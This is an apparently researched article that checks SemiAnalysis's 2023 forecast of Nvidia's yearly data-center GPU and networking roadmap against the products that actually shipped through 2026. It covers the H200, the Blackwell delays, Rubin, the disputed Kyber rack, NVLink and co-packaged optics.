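# SemiAnalysis's October 2023 report on Nvidia's annual GPU roadmap, checked against what shipped

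## What the report said, and the two views it set against each other

On 10 October 2023, SemiAnalysis published *Nvidia's Plans To Crush Competition*, by Dylan Patel and Myron Xie, which described the chips and network parts that Nvidia planned to sell for AI data centers through 2025. SemiAnalysis is a research and consulting firm that follows the semiconductor supply chain and sells its data to clients. Patel and Xie reported that Nvidia would release a new data-center GPU every year instead of every two, would adopt faster links and optics early, and was buying up scarce memory and packaging. They thought this could keep AMD, Intel and the cloud companies' own chips behind, but they also gave reasons at the start of the piece to expect that it would not.

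### AI accelerators and what goes into them

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia's accelerators are data-center GPUs, which developed from its graphics processors, and its main one in autumn 2023 was the H100. Memory speed limits how fast these chips can run, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, right beside the processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the stacks and the processor dies in one package using a process it calls CoWoS. HBM and CoWoS capacity were both scarce in 2023, and a chip designer could not build more accelerators without more of both.

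Large models need many accelerators at once, and two kinds of network connect them. A scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, joins a group of GPUs so tightly that they work as one machine. A scale-out network joins many such machines over InfiniBand, which is sold mainly by Nvidia, or over Ethernet. The GB200 NVL72, a rack that Nvidia announced in March 2024, contains both. SemiAnalysis counted 72 GPUs connected by NVLink through 18 switch chips, and 72 InfiniBand cards for traffic to the rest of the data center. The market research firm LightCounting reported a brief panic among investors who wrongly thought that NVLink had replaced InfiniBand in the new rack.

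Nvidia's data-center business was growing very quickly when the report came out. In the quarter to 29 October 2023 its revenue was $14.51 billion, up 279 percent on a year earlier, according to results Nvidia published that November. It had brought in $15.0 billion in the whole fiscal year that ended in January 2023.

### Nvidia's slide

The plan for a yearly release did not begin as a leak. Nvidia put it on slide 26 of its *Investor Presentation* of October 2023, under the heading "From Two-Year Rhythm to One-Year Rhythm". A spokesperson told CRN, for *Nvidia AI Chip Releases Move To 'One-Year Rhythm' With H100 Successors*, that the company had shown the roadmap in private investor meetings, and that "X100" was a placeholder name. The main rows of the slide look like this:

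| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | no year given | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU for servers with Intel or AMD processors | A100 | H100 | H200 | B100 | X100 |
| GPU combined with Nvidia's own Arm processor | | | GH200 | GB200 | GX200 |
| GPU for ordinary business servers | | | L40S | B40 | X40 |
| InfiniBand and Ethernet, gigabits per second | | | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |

The B100 is the first chip of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper (H100 and H200), and its column has no date. CRN dated the chip to 2024. Notebookcheck, in *New official roadmap suggests Nvidia could return to a yearly gaming GPU release schedule*, placed it between 2024 and 2025 and guessed mid-2024. The usual reading is two new GPUs in 2024 and a third in 2025, which matches Killian's count in *NVIDIA Roadmap Hints At An Annual GPU Architecture Release Cadence*. An annual cadence in this sense does not need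 a new architecture each time, since the H200 is a Hopper chip with more memory.

The slide is evidence only of what Nvidia told investors it intended. Under a disclaimer near the front of the same presentation, the products are offered "on a when-and-if-available basis" and the plans are no "commitment, promise, or legal obligation". But Nvidia does seem to have intended a one-year rhythm, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated it on a later earnings call, as Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Accelerates GPU, CPU, & AI Platform Roadmap*.

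### The free text and the paywalled part

The free part of Patel and Xie's report contains the argument for and against Nvidia, a long passage on purchasing and another on sales tactics. It ends just after the start of the roadmap discussion, which the two called the majority of the report. So the detailed predictions, which are the most interesting to check, are behind the paywall.

They still became public in Chinese. The outlet Xinzhiyuan summarized the whole report within a day or so, and two machine translations of that summary, LongPort's *NVIDIA's 25-year roadmap has been leaked!* and wallstreetcn's *Nvidia's 25-year roadmap has been revealed with surprise!*, appeared on 11 October ("25-year" here means "to 2025"). The following May, the Chinese trade outlet 半導體行業觀察 printed a longer rendering of the passages on the B100 and the X100 in *Nvidia's next-generation GPU revealed*.

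Claims on the slide are Nvidia's, and claims in the free text are in SemiAnalysis's own words. Claims from the paywalled part come from a summary that was translated into Chinese and back into English. Errors are easy to find where the summary overlaps with the free English text. Patel and Xie called Nvidia one of the most paranoid firms in the industry, but LongPort has "skeptical" and wallstreetcn has "questionable". Both translations turn $127 million of early Nvidia revenue into 127 million wafers, so that mistake probably came from the Chinese version. LongPort also names AMD as the company rushing to build servers on an Nvidia design, where Patel and Xie named SuperMicro.

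Those slips are harmless, but others concern the predictions. Both translations of the summary contrast the X100 with a B100 already in mass production. That can't be right for October 2023, because the same summary puts mass production of the B100 in the third quarter of 2024. In the longer rendering, the B100 had only "taped out", meaning Nvidia had finished the design and sent it for manufacture. That rendering also keeps a doubt, which Xinzhiyuan dropped, about whether Nvidia would have its faster NVLink circuits ready in 2024.

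The two translations contradict each other on co-packaged optics (CPO), where the parts that turn electrical signals into light sit inside the chip's package. According to LongPort, analysts believed that CPO would advance towards products between 2025 and 2026. According to wallstreetcn, it would "move further away from commercialization" in those years. The longer rendering doesn't mention optics. LongPort's reading is very likely right, because the sentence opens by saying that "although" Nvidia's CPO was "still" only a set of research slides, which makes sense only if progress follows. A few lines earlier, the same summary says Nvidia would probably put CPO into a switch chip of the X100 generation, due in 2025. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) later dated the first deployable products to 2025, though that cannot prove what Patel and Xie wrote in 2023.

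The paywalled claims about the B100 have better support. In March 2024, when Nvidia announced Blackwell, Patel, Xie and Tseng referred back to the October report in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* and gave a free description of a GPU with two very large dies made on a 4-nanometer process. A 700-watt, air-cooled version fits into existing H100 servers and keeps their connection and network speeds. The Chinese versions of the October report contain all of these details. Moyer, in *Blackwell Sets New AI Performance Bar*, called the 4-nanometer process a surprise because the market had expected 3 nanometers, so it was not a safe guess. The October text, in all its translations, says the more powerful 1,000-watt version needs water cooling, but by March Patel and colleagues had heard that air cooling would be enough.

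### Why Nvidia's lead might erode

Patel and Xie called the case against Nvidia "a very legitimate argument", and it is stronger than their report's title suggests.

Part of Nvidia's advantage is software. Developers had written AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for well over a decade, and Nvidia counted 4 million developers on its platform. Even a faster rival chip was of little use to them if it could not run their code. But by 2023 most researchers wrote in higher-level frameworks, mainly PyTorch, which was developed at Meta. PyTorch 2.0 and Triton, OpenAI's language for writing GPU code, made it easier for other chipmakers to get these programs running on their hardware. Developers then need to change little in their own programs, and the company selling a new chip does the work of supporting it. Patel and Xie thought Nvidia still had a software advantage, but a far smaller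 one than before.

Nvidia's hardware lead was also shrinking. Patel and Xie expected AMD's MI300 and Intel's Gaudi 3 to launch within months, both "technically superior" to the H100. This was a judgment about specifications, and neither chip's performance had yet been proven in customer use.

Price is probably the hardest point for Nvidia to answer. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were among the largest buyers of accelerators, and each was paying for a custom ASIC, an accelerator of its own design. Google's TPU was the most advanced and had outside users such as Apple, Anthropic and Midjourney. Amazon's Trainium2 and Microsoft's Athena were behind in design, but a custom ASIC can be a good deal worse than an H100 and still do the same work for less money, provided the company uses enough of them to cover the cost of the design. This is because Nvidia's margins are so high. In March 2024 Patel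 and colleagues put its gross margin on the H100 above 85 percent, which means a buyer pays more than six dollars for every dollar the product costs Nvidia. That includes the HBM, which Nvidia buys from others and marks up. Patel and Xie described the custom ASICs as multi-year investments that would not slow down, so one bad generation would not end the effort.

### Why Nvidia might stay ahead

The reply is about timing. The paywalled part of the report describes AMD's strategy as launching the MI300X about a year after the H100, with more computing power and more memory. If Nvidia releases a GPU every two years, a rival that launches mid-cycle has about a year to compete against an older chip. During that year it can win customers, and their engineers can get its software working. Annual Nvidia releases would take away most of that time. By the time AMD had the MI300X in volume, buyers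 would already be comparing it with the B100, and AMD's next chip, the MI400, would compete with the X100.

Patel and Xie had one piece of evidence that this was already happening. They had heard that AMD had cancelled the MI350X, a version of its chip on a newer process, in response to Nvidia's faster schedule. But they wrote that AMD had "a variety of reasons", including that the chip would have been uncompetitive with the B100 on paper.

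The paywalled part also contains an answer to the argument from margins. According to the longer rendering, Patel and Xie expected the B100 to beat Trainium2, Google's TPUv5, the MI300X, Gaudi 3 and Athena on performance and on total cost of ownership (what a buyer spends on a system over its life, including power), even after allowing for the much lower margins that buyers of those chips pay. If they were right, a cloud company would gain nothing by avoiding Nvidia's markup, because the cheaper chip's lower performance would outweigh the savings. This is the main disagreement between the two views. Patel and colleagues narrowed the claim in March 2024, when they repeated the comparison but made an exception for the Google TPU.

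Faster links and early use of optics would add to Nvidia's lead, since a large model runs on thousands of GPUs that spend part of their time waiting for one another. Nvidia had also contracted for so much HBM and CoWoS capacity that a rival with a good chip might not be able to make many.

Other observers drew the same conclusion from the slide alone. In ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Data Center Roadmap with GX200NVL GX200 X100 and X40 AI Chips*, published the same day as the SemiAnalysis report, Patrick Kennedy wrote that other AI hardware companies "should be freaked out" because the products Intel and AMD had to match would now keep changing. He also saw weaknesses, since Nvidia looked well behind Broadcom in Ethernet switches and the slide had no line for NVLink.

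The timing argument depends on each annual release being enough of an improvement to spoil a rival's launch, and the first on the list, the H200, was the old processor with better memory. Patel and Xie themselves called the strategy "very ambitious and risky", and their prediction that Nvidia would far outdo its competitors was conditional.

### A third possibility: cover for a late chip

Timothy Prickett Morgan of The Next Platform, a trade publication on data-center hardware, read the roadmap less favorably on 12 October. Under the two-year cadence, he had expected Blackwell between March and May 2024. The roadmap instead showed the H200 in that slot and Blackwell in a column without a date, with the X100 suspiciously close behind Blackwell. Morgan suggested that Nvidia might be presenting a delay as an acceleration, with the H200 as a stopgap to draw attention from AMD's MI300X.

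Morgan also doubted that the yearly pace was new. Nvidia released its Pascal GPU in April 2016 and its successor, Volta, thirteen months later, in May 2017. Ampere took another three years, and Hopper followed after twenty-two months. The "two-year rhythm" in Nvidia's heading was at best an average. Morgan called the new plan "a kind of return to form" and said it would be very hard to keep up without some slippage.

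Morgan's other objection is more damaging to the timing argument. When demand is three to five times what Nvidia can deliver, how many chips it can make matters more than how often it releases a new one. Customers who cannot get an H100 will buy whatever they can get. Morgan's example was Intel's Gaudi 2, which was finding buyers even though its product line had no future and nobody would have bought it in normal times.

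Supply limits rivals too, so this does not put Morgan among those who expected Nvidia's lead to erode. Morgan thought the most important fact might be that Nvidia had the cash to corner the market for HBM and CoWoS. If so, Patel and Xie were right to expect Nvidia to stay ahead, but its purchasing would have contributed more than the yearly schedule they emphasized.

### What would decide between them

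The two views disagree on three points that later events can test. The first is whether Nvidia kept to its yearly schedule, and whether that left AMD and the makers of custom ASICs without an older Nvidia chip to beat. The second is whether the faster links and optics in Nvidia's networking plan reached customers before its competitors' did. The third is whether Nvidia's supply purchases and its habit of favoring customers who bought more of its products kept rivals small, or whether the shortage sent buyers to those rivals.

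For all three, this report uses the date of volume shipment, when customers receive a product in quantity, and not the dates of announcements, samples or statements that a chip is "in production". The choice matters for the H100, which Nvidia announced in March 2022, was shipping late that year, and put under 2023 on the slide. It matters more for the B100, which Nvidia announced on schedule in March 2024. Some months later, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had in effect cancelled the server boards for it, apart from some low initial volumes.

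## Did a new data-center GPU ship every year?

Nvidia shipped a new data-center GPU in volume in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so taken literally, the answer is yes. But two of the four products that followed the H100 revised an existing architecture, and the B100, which Patel and Xie described in the most detail, almost certainly never sold in volume.

### The H200

Nvidia's slide put the H200 in 2024, and the company announced it on 13 November 2023, five weeks after the SemiAnalysis report. NVIDIA (2023) described it as the first GPU with HBM3E, a faster generation of HBM, and listed 141 GB of memory running at 4.8 terabytes per second (TB/s). Nvidia compared these figures with those of the A100, the generation before the H100, which makes the improvement look bigger than it was. The H100 has the same Hopper processor as the H200, with 80 GB of memory at 3.35 TB/s, so the H200 offered 76 percent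 more memory and 43 percent more bandwidth. Nvidia still expected it to run Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model, nearly twice as fast as the H100.

Nvidia planned to start shipping the H200 in the second quarter of 2024. That August it told investors that the H200 had begun ramping in the quarter to July, with deliveries to large cloud companies. The H200 therefore shipped on schedule or within a few weeks of it. It was the easiest item on the roadmap because its boards work in H100 systems, so server makers had little to redesign.

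### Blackwell on paper

Nvidia launched Blackwell on 18 March 2024 in three versions. The B100 and B200 were GPUs for ordinary servers, and the GB200 combined two GPUs with a Grace CPU. According to Smith (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, each GPU has two dies, both about as large as chipmaking equipment can print. Each die holds 104 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion on the H100's single die, and a 10 TB/s link lets the two dies work as one GPU.

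Patel and Xie seem to have worked out that the GPU would have two dies partly from the size of the substrate Nvidia was ordering from its supplier Ibiden. They also got the manufacturing process right, or nearly right. The summary lists TSMC's N4P, and Nvidia calls its process 4NP, an improved version of the one used for the H100. According to LongPort's translation, Nvidia did not use TSMC's 3-nanometer process because it was not mature enough for such a large chip. In March 2024 Patel and colleagues blamed problems with N3B, the first version of that process. Because Nvidia could not shrink its transistors much, it doubled the amount of silicon.

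The memory predictions are easy to check with a little arithmetic. A stack of HBM3E has 1,024 data lines, and the pin speed is the number of bits each line carries per second. Dividing by eight turns bits into bytes:

bandwidth = stacks × 1,024 bits × pin speed ÷ 8

The summary listed the B100 with 8 or 12 memory stacks, running at 6.4 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per pin in the air-cooled version and up to 9.2 Gb/s in the liquid-cooled one. With eight stacks, those speeds give total bandwidths of 6.6 and 9.4 terabytes per second (TB/s). Nvidia published 8 TB/s for every version, or about 8 Gb/s per pin. The forecast for the air-cooled chip was nearly a fifth too low, and no version reached the upper figure. Smith noted that memory makers had designed HBM3E for 9.2 Gb/s or better and that Nvidia often runs its server memory below the maximum. The 9.2 Gb/s figure may therefore have been the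 suppliers' rating rather than Nvidia's plan.

The capacity forecast was more accurate. The summary listed 24 GB stacks, and eight of them make 192 GB, the capacity Nvidia announced. Twelve would have made 288 GB, which Nvidia reached a year later with eight taller stacks of 36 GB each.

Two smaller predictions failed. One was that liquid cooling would be necessary at 1,000 watts. The other was that Nvidia would soon replace Grace with a new Arm processor, so the summary treated the G in GB200 as a placeholder. The GB200 shipped with Grace, and Grace's successor, Vera, came only with the next architecture.

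### The delay, and what happened to the B100

According to the summary, early B100 samples would ship in the second quarter of 2024 and mass production would begin in the third. Nvidia had reportedly first wanted a 1,000-watt chip but settled for 700 watts to save time, which reduced its performance somewhat. According to Smith, the B100 had about 78 percent of the B200's computing power, but about 80 percent more than the H100 it would replace.

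In August 2024, *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) reported that Blackwell was delayed by several months because of problems with its packaging, the way its parts fit together. In the older version of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology, the processor and memory sit on one thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Large slabs are brittle, and Blackwell needed a larger one than TSMC could practically make. Blackwell became the first high-volume chip to use CoWoS-L, which replaces the slab with an organic layer that has small silicon bridges embedded in it.

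These materials expand by different amounts when they heat up, so the package can warp. The bridges must also be placed very accurately, especially those that carry the 10 TB/s link between the two dies. Patel and colleagues reported rumors that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the top wiring layers of the GPU itself. TSMC was also short of CoWoS-L capacity and was still converting older production lines.

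Nvidia confirmed part of this later in the month. It told investors that it had changed the GPU's mask (the pattern from which TSMC prints the chip) to improve the yield, and that customers had received samples in the quarter ending in July. It said volume production would begin in the quarter ending in January 2025, and it reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for that quarter. So the prediction about samples was about right, and the one about volume production was off by roughly four months.

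According to the October summary, Nvidia had rejected hybrid bonding, AMD's method of joining dies directly to one another, because Nvidia needed high volume at a tolerable cost. The method it chose instead delayed production.

With too few working packages, Nvidia gave nearly all of them to the GB200 racks. Patel and colleagues expected a different chip, the B200A, to replace both the B100 and the B200 in eight-GPU servers. It would have a single die and four memory stacks, with up to 144 GB at up to 4 TB/s, which is less bandwidth than the H200 has. The point of this weaker chip was that TSMC could package it by the older method. (The October summary had guessed at something similar for the B40 on Nvidia's slide, half a B100 with four or six stacks.)

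Nvidia did keep the B200, however. In March 2025, *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) said that the next Blackwell revision would replace the eight-GPU B200 board. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) said that most Blackwell GPUs had gone into racks, but that the eight-GPU format still existed. Neither mentions B100 sales. No published figure rules them out, and Nvidia may have delivered a few boards early on, but it is hard to believe that it sold the chip in quantity with so little record of it.

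Patel and Xie expected the B100 to launch quickly because it would fit into servers that customers already had. Blackwell mostly arrived in liquid-cooled racks drawing about 125 kilowatts, when most data centers supplied 12 to 20 kilowatts per rack. This weakens the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. Patel and colleagues reported in August 2024 that Nvidia was making up for part of the Blackwell shortfall by selling Hopper chips for longer.

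### What the "X100" turned out to be

The summary dated the X100 to 2025, one year after the B100. In 2025 Nvidia delivered Blackwell Ultra, or B300, which has 288 GB of memory, up from the B200's 192 GB, with the same 8 TB/s bandwidth. Patel and colleagues put its computing power more than 50 percent above the B200's at 4-bit precision, a coarse number format used mainly for running finished models. Nvidia made room for this by removing many of the 64-bit circuits that scientific simulations need.

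Blackwell Ultra also calculates exponentials 2.5 times as fast as the first Blackwell. This matters because language models spend much of their time on attention, a step that combines matrix multiplication with calculating exponentials. The matrix circuits had become much faster with each generation, but the exponential circuits had not. On Hopper at 8-bit precision, the two parts took equally long, so programmers had to overlap them perfectly or lose time. The faster exponentials are useful to AI customers, but the chip still belongs to the Blackwell generation.

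Nvidia said in May 2025 that production shipments of Blackwell Ultra would begin before the end of July. By the quarter ending in October, Blackwell Ultra made up about two-thirds of Nvidia's Blackwell sales.

This was the X100, and it was on time, if the name only meant the next product. But the summary treats the X100 as a new architecture. Nvidia names its architectures after scientists, and the summary suggests that the X might stand for the Chinese physicist Xie Xide. The slide also suggests a new architecture, because X replaces B there just as B had replaced H.

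The next architecture is Rubin. Its GPU has two large dies made on a 3-nanometer process and eight stacks of HBM4, the next generation of memory, though the capacity stays at 288 GB. Chu and colleagues put its performance at 3.5 times that of the GB200's GPUs at 4 bits, but only about 1.6 times at 16 bits.

HBM4 doubles the data lines to 2,048 per stack, so that number replaces 1,024 in the earlier formula. Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s, which matches eight stacks at 6.4 Gb/s per line. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues printed 20.5 TB/s next to that same line speed, which must be a mistake. To catch up with AMD, Nvidia then asked its suppliers for much faster memory, and 10.8 Gb/s per line gives 22 TB/s. Chu and colleagues heard that the suppliers were struggling and thought the first units would be closer to 20 TB/s.

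Rubin reached customers in volume in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that shipments were beginning, and on 17 November NVIDIA announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack "has shipped". Shilov's (2026) *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reported that Vera Rubin brought in the expected $20 billion in its first quarter. That is nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If the X100 was meant to be the next architecture, it came about a year late by the summary's timetable.

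Rubin's launch went much better than Blackwell's. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reported that the largest cloud companies had Vera Rubin in production within about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. One likely reason is that Rubin uses nearly the same Oberon rack as Blackwell. Nvidia had also removed the compute trays' internal cables, which Chu and colleagues called the main point of failure when assembling the earlier racks.

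### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

Nvidia's product for 2027 is Rubin Ultra. In March 2025, Nvidia said it would have four large dies and 16 stacks of memory in one package. It would also introduce a new rack, Kyber, which turns the compute trays on their sides to fit 144 GPU packages instead of 72.

On 6 July 2026 SemiAnalysis posted that Kyber had been delayed by more than twelve months, to 2028. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026) quotes the reason, that the midplane, a circuit board connecting the compute trays to the switches behind them, remained hard to manufacture. 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* says that the midplane has 78 layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer boards, and that using copper cabling instead would require more than 20,000 cables.

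SemiAnalysis added that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design that placed two current racks back to back, because cloud companies disliked its layout and the work of running it. It said Nvidia had also cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra and kept only a two-die version with about half the performance. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) noted that this left Nvidia with no proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond the Oberon rack.

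Nvidia denied that its Kyber rack was delayed and said its roadmap was unchanged, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). Supply-chain sources in Taiwan said a late rack was unlikely to change the chip schedule, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026).

In Tokyo on 15 July, Jensen Huang called reports of possible manufacturing delays to Nvidia's next systems "not true" (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). But Shilov (2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*) noted that Huang had not addressed the rumor about Kyber.

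In November, after Huang's resignation, interim chief executive Colette Kress said the roadmap was "on track". Kerravala lists Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman, the next architecture, for 2028. That schedule is for chips and does not specify which racks they will go into. Nvidia could keep its yearly schedule by delivering Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks in 2027, even if the Kyber rack came a year late. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell more Oberon racks to fill the gap.

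The dispute over Kyber is unresolved as of early December 2026. SemiAnalysis was right about the Blackwell delay in 2024 but wrong about the B200A. This is some reason to trust its report of a manufacturing problem more than its account of what Nvidia will sell instead.

### Counting the months

Nvidia usually states only the fiscal quarter in which volume shipments began. The table uses the last month of that quarter, so each interval could be wrong by up to three months. The table starts with the H100, which began shipping in the quarter that ended in October 2022.

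| Product | Quarter of first volume shipments, to | Months since the last new product | Months since the last new architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 (Hopper) | October 2022 | | |
| H200 (Hopper, revised) | July 2024 | 21 | |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | January 2025 | 6 | 27 |
| Blackwell Ultra (Blackwell, revised) | July 2025 | 6 | |
| Vera Rubin (Rubin) | October 2026 | 15 | 21 |
| Average | | 12 | 24 |

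The average interval between new products is exactly twelve months, which supports "annual" in the sense of Nvidia's slide. But no single interval is close to a year, and the average includes the long wait for the H200, most of which came before the roadmap. The interval between new architectures is two years, the pace Nvidia said it was leaving behind.

There is a good case for counting revisions as new GPUs. Nvidia's slide included the H200, a revised Hopper, in the one-year rhythm from the start, so readers could see that revisions would count. Nvidia listed three main GPUs for 2024 and 2025 and delivered three, though Blackwell came mostly in racks and the third was not the new architecture that the letter X implied. Revisions also matter to buyers, because memory capacity often limits how well a GPU runs a large language model, and the two revisions raised it by 76 and 50 percent.

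The stricter count is the better test of Patel and Xie's argument about timing. The H200 added no computing power and Blackwell Ultra added no memory bandwidth, so each left one of a rival's targets unchanged. New architectures also came no faster than before. Timothy Prickett Morgan had counted 22 months between the releases of Ampere and Hopper, and the two architectures since then took 27 and 21 months. Even on the generous count, a rival that launched three months after Blackwell Ultra had a year before Rubin arrived, the same length as the opening Patel and Xie saw in the old two-year schedule.

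## Did the networking plan arrive on time?

Nvidia's electrical links arrived roughly when Patel and Xie had heard they would, and its optics came later. The fast NVLink circuits that most of the industry thought impossible by 2024 shipped with the first Blackwell racks, in the quarter ending January 2025. Faster network cards shipped up to a year later than Nvidia's slide showed. Switches with built-in optics did not reach a large customer until November 2026, and none of them carries NVLink traffic.

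### 224G SerDes and NVLink

Inside a chip, data moves over many slow parallel wires, but the chip's edge has limited room for connections. A circuit there called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) packs outgoing data into one very fast stream and unpacks incoming streams. One stream in one direction is called a lane, and it runs over a pair of copper wires.

Older SerDes switch between two voltages, so each symbol carries one bit. Faster ones use four voltages to send two bits per symbol. This doubles the data rate at the same symbol rate, but the gaps between neighboring voltages shrink to a third, and the receiver misreads more symbols. The sender adds redundant bits so the receiver can correct most of the errors. A 200G Ethernet lane sends 106.25 billion symbols per second, or 212.5 gigabits, of which 200 are usable data. Circuits of this class are rated "224G".

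Patel and Xie had heard rumors that the B100's NVLink would use 224G SerDes in 2024 or 2025. According to LongPort, most of the industry outside Nvidia thought nobody could make 224G reliable by 2024. Google, Meta and Amazon were aiming to mass-produce accelerators with it in 2026 or 2027.

The rumor was right about Blackwell, though the B100 itself hardly sold. Each Blackwell GPU has 18 fifth-generation NVLink connections, with two lanes in each direction:

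18 links × 2 lanes × 200 Gb/s = 7,200 Gb/s = 900 GB/s each way

Nvidia adds the two directions and advertises 1.8 TB/s. FiberMall's *GB200 Interconnect Architecture Analysis* explains that a network engineer would rate one of these links at 400 gigabits per second, while Nvidia rates it at 100 gigabytes per second. The H100 had the same number of links and lanes, but each lane ran at 100 Gb/s, so the whole improvement came from the faster SerDes.

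The GB200 NVL72 rack also joined 72 GPUs by NVLink, where an ordinary H100 server joined eight. Each GPU has 18 links, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. That makes 1,296 links, or 5,184 pairs of copper wires, in a bundle that NVIDIA's *NVLink Fusion* (2025) calls the spine. Copper can carry a 200G lane only a meter or two, which is largely why Nvidia packed the GPUs so tightly and had to cool them with liquid.

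The length of Nvidia's lead is harder to establish, but it was between one and three years if Google, Meta and Amazon kept to their targets. Broadcom announced in June 2025 that it was shipping the Tomahawk 6, which has 200G lanes, but that is an Ethernet switch chip rather than an accelerator. Chu and colleagues noted that Google built TPU systems at rack scale before Nvidia's GB200, and that Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's Helios racks were catching up by February 2026.

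NVLink 6, which shipped with Rubin, doubled the speed again to 3.6 TB/s per GPU, this time without faster lanes. Nvidia could not double the lane speed to 448G, as Patel, Xie and Nishball explained in *Nvidia* (2026), so it made each pair of wires carry 200 Gb/s in both directions at once. A Blackwell GPU has 72 pairs, 36 for sending and 36 for receiving. In their calculation for Rubin Ultra, all 72 pairs do both, which gives 14.4 terabits per second, or 1.8 TB/s, each way.

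### 800G and 1,600G networks

Traffic that leaves the rack goes through network cards to the scale-out network. In its October 2023 presentation, NVIDIA promised 800G for the B100's generation and 1,600G for 2025.

According to LongPort, Patel and Xie expected the first B100 servers to keep Nvidia's existing network card, ConnectX-7, which gives each GPU 400G. They expected the 800G card, ConnectX-8, to come with the later liquid-cooled version. They were right about the first servers but slightly optimistic about ConnectX-8, since even the liquid-cooled GB200 racks used ConnectX-7. According to SemiAnalysis, ConnectX-8 arrived with the B300, the revised Blackwell.

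| Scale-out speed per GPU | Year on Nvidia's slide | Network card | Volume shipments, quarter to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800G | none given, usually read as 2024 | ConnectX-8 | July 2025 |
| 1,600G | 2025 | two ConnectX-9 | October 2026 |

The 1,600G figure is correct only on a generous reading that counts bandwidth per GPU instead of per port. Each Rubin GPU gets 1,600G from two 800G cards, and the ports are no faster than before. When NVIDIA (2025) launched its optical switches, it advertised 1.6 terabits per second per port, but every configuration it listed has ports of 800G or 200G.

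The summary predicted that ConnectX-8 would use eight 100G lanes, but Nvidia used four 200G lanes. The summary also warned that moving to 800G would halve the number of ports on each switch, because the B100 generation would still use switches with a total capacity of 51.2 terabits per second (Tb/s). Such a switch has 128 ports at 400G and 64 at 800G.

Switches with fewer ports can connect far fewer GPUs. In a fat tree, the usual layout, each switch in the bottom layer uses half its ports for GPUs and half for the layer above. Two layers of switches with *k* ports each can connect *k*²/2 GPUs. That is 8,192 GPUs with 128 ports and 2,048 with 64, so doubling the speed would have cut the largest two-layer network to a quarter of its size.

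On InfiniBand, Nvidia avoided the problem with a bigger switch. The Quantum-X800 has 144 ports of 800G, enough to connect 10,368 GPUs with two layers of switches. Each of its four switch chips handles one 200G lane from every port.

The summary was correct that a 102.4 Tb/s Ethernet switch would have to wait. Nvidia's switch with that capacity, Spectrum-6, belongs to the Vera Rubin generation. In 2026 Nvidia described it as "arriving" at its first customers, including CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 has the same capacity and came out first, so Patrick Kennedy's 2023 remark that Nvidia trailed Broadcom in Ethernet switches still held.

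### PCIe 6.0 and 7.0

A network card also has to get its data to the GPU, normally over PCIe. A PCIe 5.0 slot with 16 lanes moves about 64 GB/s each way. That is enough for a 400G card, which needs 50 GB/s, but not for an 800G card, which needs 100 GB/s. PCIe 6.0 doubles the speed of each lane by switching to the same four-level signaling that 224G SerDes use.

Patel and Xie expected the first B100 to stay on PCIe 5.0, partly to fit existing servers and partly because nothing else was ready for 6.0. According to LongPort, AMD, Intel and Nvidia's own CPU team were all a long way from supporting it in their processors. Broadcom and Astera Labs would not mass-produce PCIe 6.0 retimers until the end of the year, presumably 2024. A retimer reads a weakened signal and sends on a clean copy, and large server boards need many of them.

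PCIe 6.0 seems to have first reached Nvidia's customers in volume with the ConnectX-8 network card, in mid-2025. The card has a built-in PCIe 6.0 switch, as the summary had predicted, so it can exchange data with a GPU at the higher speed even if the server's processor supports only 5.0. SemiAnalysis noted that Nvidia's eight-module B300 board no longer had Astera's retimers.

The industry group PCI-SIG published the PCIe 7.0 standard in June 2025. Vera Rubin uses 6.0, and no Nvidia product on sale appears to use 7.0. The available sources do not include Patel and Xie's prediction about 7.0. They mention 7.0 in their title and promise to discuss it, but the free text ends before they do, and LongPort only lists it as a topic.

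### Co-packaged optics

Links between racks are usually too long for copper, so they use glass fiber. In most switches, a pluggable module on the front panel turns the electrical signal into light. The signal first crosses the circuit board and a connector. At 200G per lane, it can lose up to 22 decibels on the way, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, which leaves less than 1 percent of its power. The module needs a processor to reconstruct the data, and a port often draws 30 watts.

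CPO puts the converter right beside the switch chip. The signal loss falls to about 4 decibels, which leaves 40 percent of the signal's power, and the extra processor is no longer needed. Nvidia says each port can use as little as 9 watts.

The drawback is that a technician can quickly replace a failed module but not a converter sealed inside a package, so Nvidia keeps the lasers outside the package. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* describes a 144-port switch with 18 removable laser modules, each supplying eight ports.

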